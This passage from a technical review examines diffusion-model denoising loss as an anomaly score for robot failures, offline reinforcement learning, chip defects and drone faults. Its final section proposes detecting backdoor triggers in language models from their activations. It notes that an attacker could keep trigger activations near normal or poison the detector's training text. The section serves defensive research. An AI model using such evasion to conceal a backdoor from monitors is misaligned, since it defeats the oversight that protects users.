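The logpZO score is the squared length of Z_O. Xu and colleagues expect Z_O to look like ordinary Gaussian noise for familiar observations and to be larger for unfamiliar ones. A perfectly trained network, however, would return zero, because a clean observation contains no information about the noise that training would pair it with, and the best guess at Z is therefore its average, which is zero. If so, logpZO measures only the network's error and has no irreducible part, so it should depend less than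 the denoising loss on how complex an observation is.

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold using complete successful runs instead of single training examples. It averages the score at each time step across these runs and uses conformal prediction to set a band around that average. The band is wide enough that a new successful run under the same conditions should have at most a 5% chance of leaving it at any point. This controls the false alarm rate per run, which Diff-DAgger's quantile does not.

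Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. With the best-performing score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures somewhat overstate the performance a user could expect, because a user would have to pick a score in advance. logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on real robots.

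On the real robots, thresholds set under normal conditions often failed when conditions changed. Xu and colleagues crumpled a towel that the robot had to fold, and put an unfamiliar blue spatula next to it, or replaced a white towel with a green one. The robot sometimes succeeded anyway, but most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly all the successful runs. Unfamiliar observations do not always lead to failure, so a detector that is good at recognizing them can be poor at detecting failures.

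FIPER addresses this by requiring two signs at once. The first is an unfamiliar observation, detected by a small network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on normal observations. Its copies are less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The second is high entropy among many action sequences generated for the same observation. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78 over five tasks, compared with 0.69 for logpZO. Requiring both signs led to false alarms in 35% of successful runs, compared with 95% when either sign was enough and the threshold type was the same. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all of the methods may perform worse on a new task.

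FIPER's action entropy alone reached 0.74, and it may measure nearly the same thing as Diff-DAgger's loss. The entropy of what a model generates is the average of −log p over its own samples. Kong and colleagues' equation implies that the loss on those samples estimates this entropy if the noise levels are weighted correctly. Diff-DAgger uses different weights and a single plan, whereas FIPER generates a batch of plans. Nobody seems to have tested which works better.

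### Unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller only from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards. The controller may overestimate the value of actions missing from the record. To find such actions, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, train a diffusion model on the recorded actions, conditioned on the state. They add a randomly chosen level of noise to a proposed action, remove it in one step and measure the distance between the result and the original action.

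The threshold is a percentile of the same error on the training data, from the 60th to the 99th depending on the task. At the 60th percentile, the method treats 40% of the recorded actions as unfamiliar, so the threshold is more a setting for how cautious the training is than a boundary between normal and foreign actions.

A flagged action can still be good. The method predicts the state the action would lead to and scores that state with a second, unconditional diffusion model. Training favours the flagged action if the predicted state is familiar and at least as valuable as the state that the best familiar action leads to. Otherwise, training penalises it.

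Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 recorded actions and 5,000 synthetic foreign ones at each of three noise scales. The AUROC was 0.964 at a scale of 0.5, 0.998 at 1 and 1.000 at 5. With a threshold that flagged 0.9% of the recorded actions, recall at the same three scales was 58%, 97% and 100%. Random disturbances are easy to detect by reconstruction error because they make an action less predictable. The test does not cover foreign actions that are simpler than the recorded ones. Simpler inputs can have a lower loss, as house numbers did compared with CIFAR-10 photographs.

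The controllers' final scores are little help in judging the detector. The full method averaged 93.2 points over nine simulated walking and hopping tasks, compared with 93.0 for A2PR, which relies on an older type of generative model. Penalising every flagged action alike gave about 91.6.

### Defective chips

*Diffuse to Detect* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain denoising loss as the score in chip testing. Some chips pass every functional test but contain a flaw that makes them fail later, for example in a car. Their electrical measurements may be slightly unusual. Yin and colleagues compress more than a thousand measurements per chip into 128 numbers, add an encoding of the chip's position on the silicon wafer, and train a diffusion model on healthy chips only.

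A chip's score is its loss averaged over ten of the 1,000 timesteps, from 100 to 550. On the cosine schedule, about 97% of the signal variance remains at step 100 and about 42% at step 550. The range excludes both extremes, where the loss depends least on the example. The threshold is set to reject the 5% of healthy test chips with the highest losses, representing the share of good chips a factory might be willing to lose.

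The first dataset contains only seven defective chips. The loss had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.716 for the best of 21 other methods, and caught three of the seven, while no other method caught more than one. With so few defects, chance alone can move an AUROC by about 0.1. Yin and colleagues also used these same seven chips to choose the best of several network designs. Adding a fourth block to their three-block network reduced the number caught from three to one, and dividing the input more coarsely lowered the AUROC to 0.343.

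The paper's description of the second dataset lists 41 defective chips, but the paper later reports that the method caught "all 7 anomalies". The AUROC was 0.639. It would be at least 0.95 if every defective chip had a higher loss than 95% of the healthy ones, so the correct reading must be 7 out of 41, a recall of 17%. The next best method had a recall of 15%.

Precision was very low in both cases. A factory would discard about 156 healthy chips to catch three defective ones in the first dataset, and about 1,700 to catch seven in the second. This might still be worthwhile if a failure in a car costs far more than a chip. The results also show that a narrow normal state is not enough when the defects are subtle and rare.

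The detector also relied heavily on the chip's position on the wafer. Without position information, the AUROC on the first dataset fell from 0.771 to about 0.54, close to chance. Healthy chips at the edge of a wafer differ systematically from those in the centre, so whether a measurement is suspicious can depend on the chip's position.

### Predicted noise in drone sensors

In *Diffuse to Detect*, which shares its title with another paper, Gong, Du and You (2025) look for faults in drones. They add a very small amount of noise to the current sensor readings and have a network predict that noise, conditioned on recent readings. Their score depends only on the prediction, whereas a denoising loss compares the prediction with the added noise.

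At weak noise, an unusual value raises the expected square of the predicted noise by a much larger proportion than it raises the loss. In the Gaussian example with 99% of the signal variance remaining, a value three standard deviations from the mean has a loss of about 1.07, only 8% above the average of 0.99. The expected square of the predicted noise is 0.089, about nine times the average of 0.010. Nearly all of the loss comes from random noise that no model could predict, whereas the prediction depends mostly on how far the value lies from the mean. A detector that needs weak noise to detect small deviations may therefore do better with the prediction than with the loss.

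Gong and colleagues describe two ways to score the prediction that go beyond thresholding its size. One compares it with stored predictions for normal data, for example by measuring its distance to the nearest ones. The other feeds it to a second network that learns to give normal predictions a low score. Both train with the diffusion model and use noised copies of normal readings as stand-ins for anomalies. The researchers set the threshold by fitting a statistical model to the highest scores on normal data and choosing a value that about one in 1,000 normal readings should exceed.

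The method was tested on 47 drone flights with engine failures or stuck control surfaces. Both versions had at least 99.1% precision and 96.8% recall, while an earlier transformer-based detector had 87.2% precision and 94.4% recall. The paper also claims zero false positives on these flights, which contradicts its reported precision of less than 100%. On a second set of 70 flights, precision was again about 99%, and recall was 94.2% for the version using stored predictions and 90.3% for the version using a second network. The transformer caught every fault in this set, but its precision was only 53.6%.

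These results are much better than those for chips, but an engine failure changes many readings at once, and about a sixth of the data in the first set comes from after a fault. Unlike an attacker, a failing engine also does not adapt to the detector. The drone tests had no baseline that used the denoising loss, so they do not show how much changing the score contributed.

### Records made of categories

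Gaussian noise does not suit records made of categories, such as a login entry with a user, country and device type. A masked diffusion model can instead hide some of the fields and predict them from the rest, as some language models do with hidden words. The loss on a hidden field is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true value. If a user logs in from the usual country 95% of the time, that country has a loss of 0.05. A country with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9.

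But a harmless serial number that takes any of 1,000 values with equal probability also has a loss of 6.9 in every record. Some fields are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to anomalies, much as gravel is hard to denoise in a photograph. Adding up the raw losses would let these fields dominate the total. Comparing each field's loss with its normal range would remove this effect.

### Activations of language models

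The same idea could apply to a neural network's activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues trained diffusion models on the activations of a language model and suggest that a high loss might reveal unusual ones, but they leave this to future work. If a hidden trigger in a prompt causes unusual activations, a diffusion model trained on normal activations might detect them even if the prompt looks harmless.

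As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested this suggestion, either on backdoors or on other unusual activations. The nearest evidence is Järve, Haavel and Kull's work on image-classifier features, where a diffusion model's likelihood worked well on some datasets but did worse than a simple Gaussian on ImageNet-200.

The task also differs from chip testing in that a language model's normal activations vary enormously, because it processes recipes, computer code, poems and tables of figures. Rare but harmless text could have a higher loss than a trigger, and a short trigger might affect the activations at only a few words. Another difficulty is the diffusion model's own error, which is a substantial part of the loss in Luo and colleagues' models. This error could be largest on rare text, because the diffusion model has had the least training on it.

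Detection would also depend on which text produced the diffusion model's training activations. If that text included triggered prompts, the diffusion model may learn to denoise their activations, just as a model trained on a poisoned dataset learns to denoise triggered images. If the text was all clean, the trigger's activations may stand out, unless the attacker has trained the language model to keep them close to normal ones, much as the IBA attack does with an image generator.

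A useful experiment would be to implant several known backdoors in a language model, train the diffusion model on activations from clean text, and compare the loss on triggered prompts with the loss on both typical prompts and rare but harmless ones. A fitted Gaussian would serve as a baseline.
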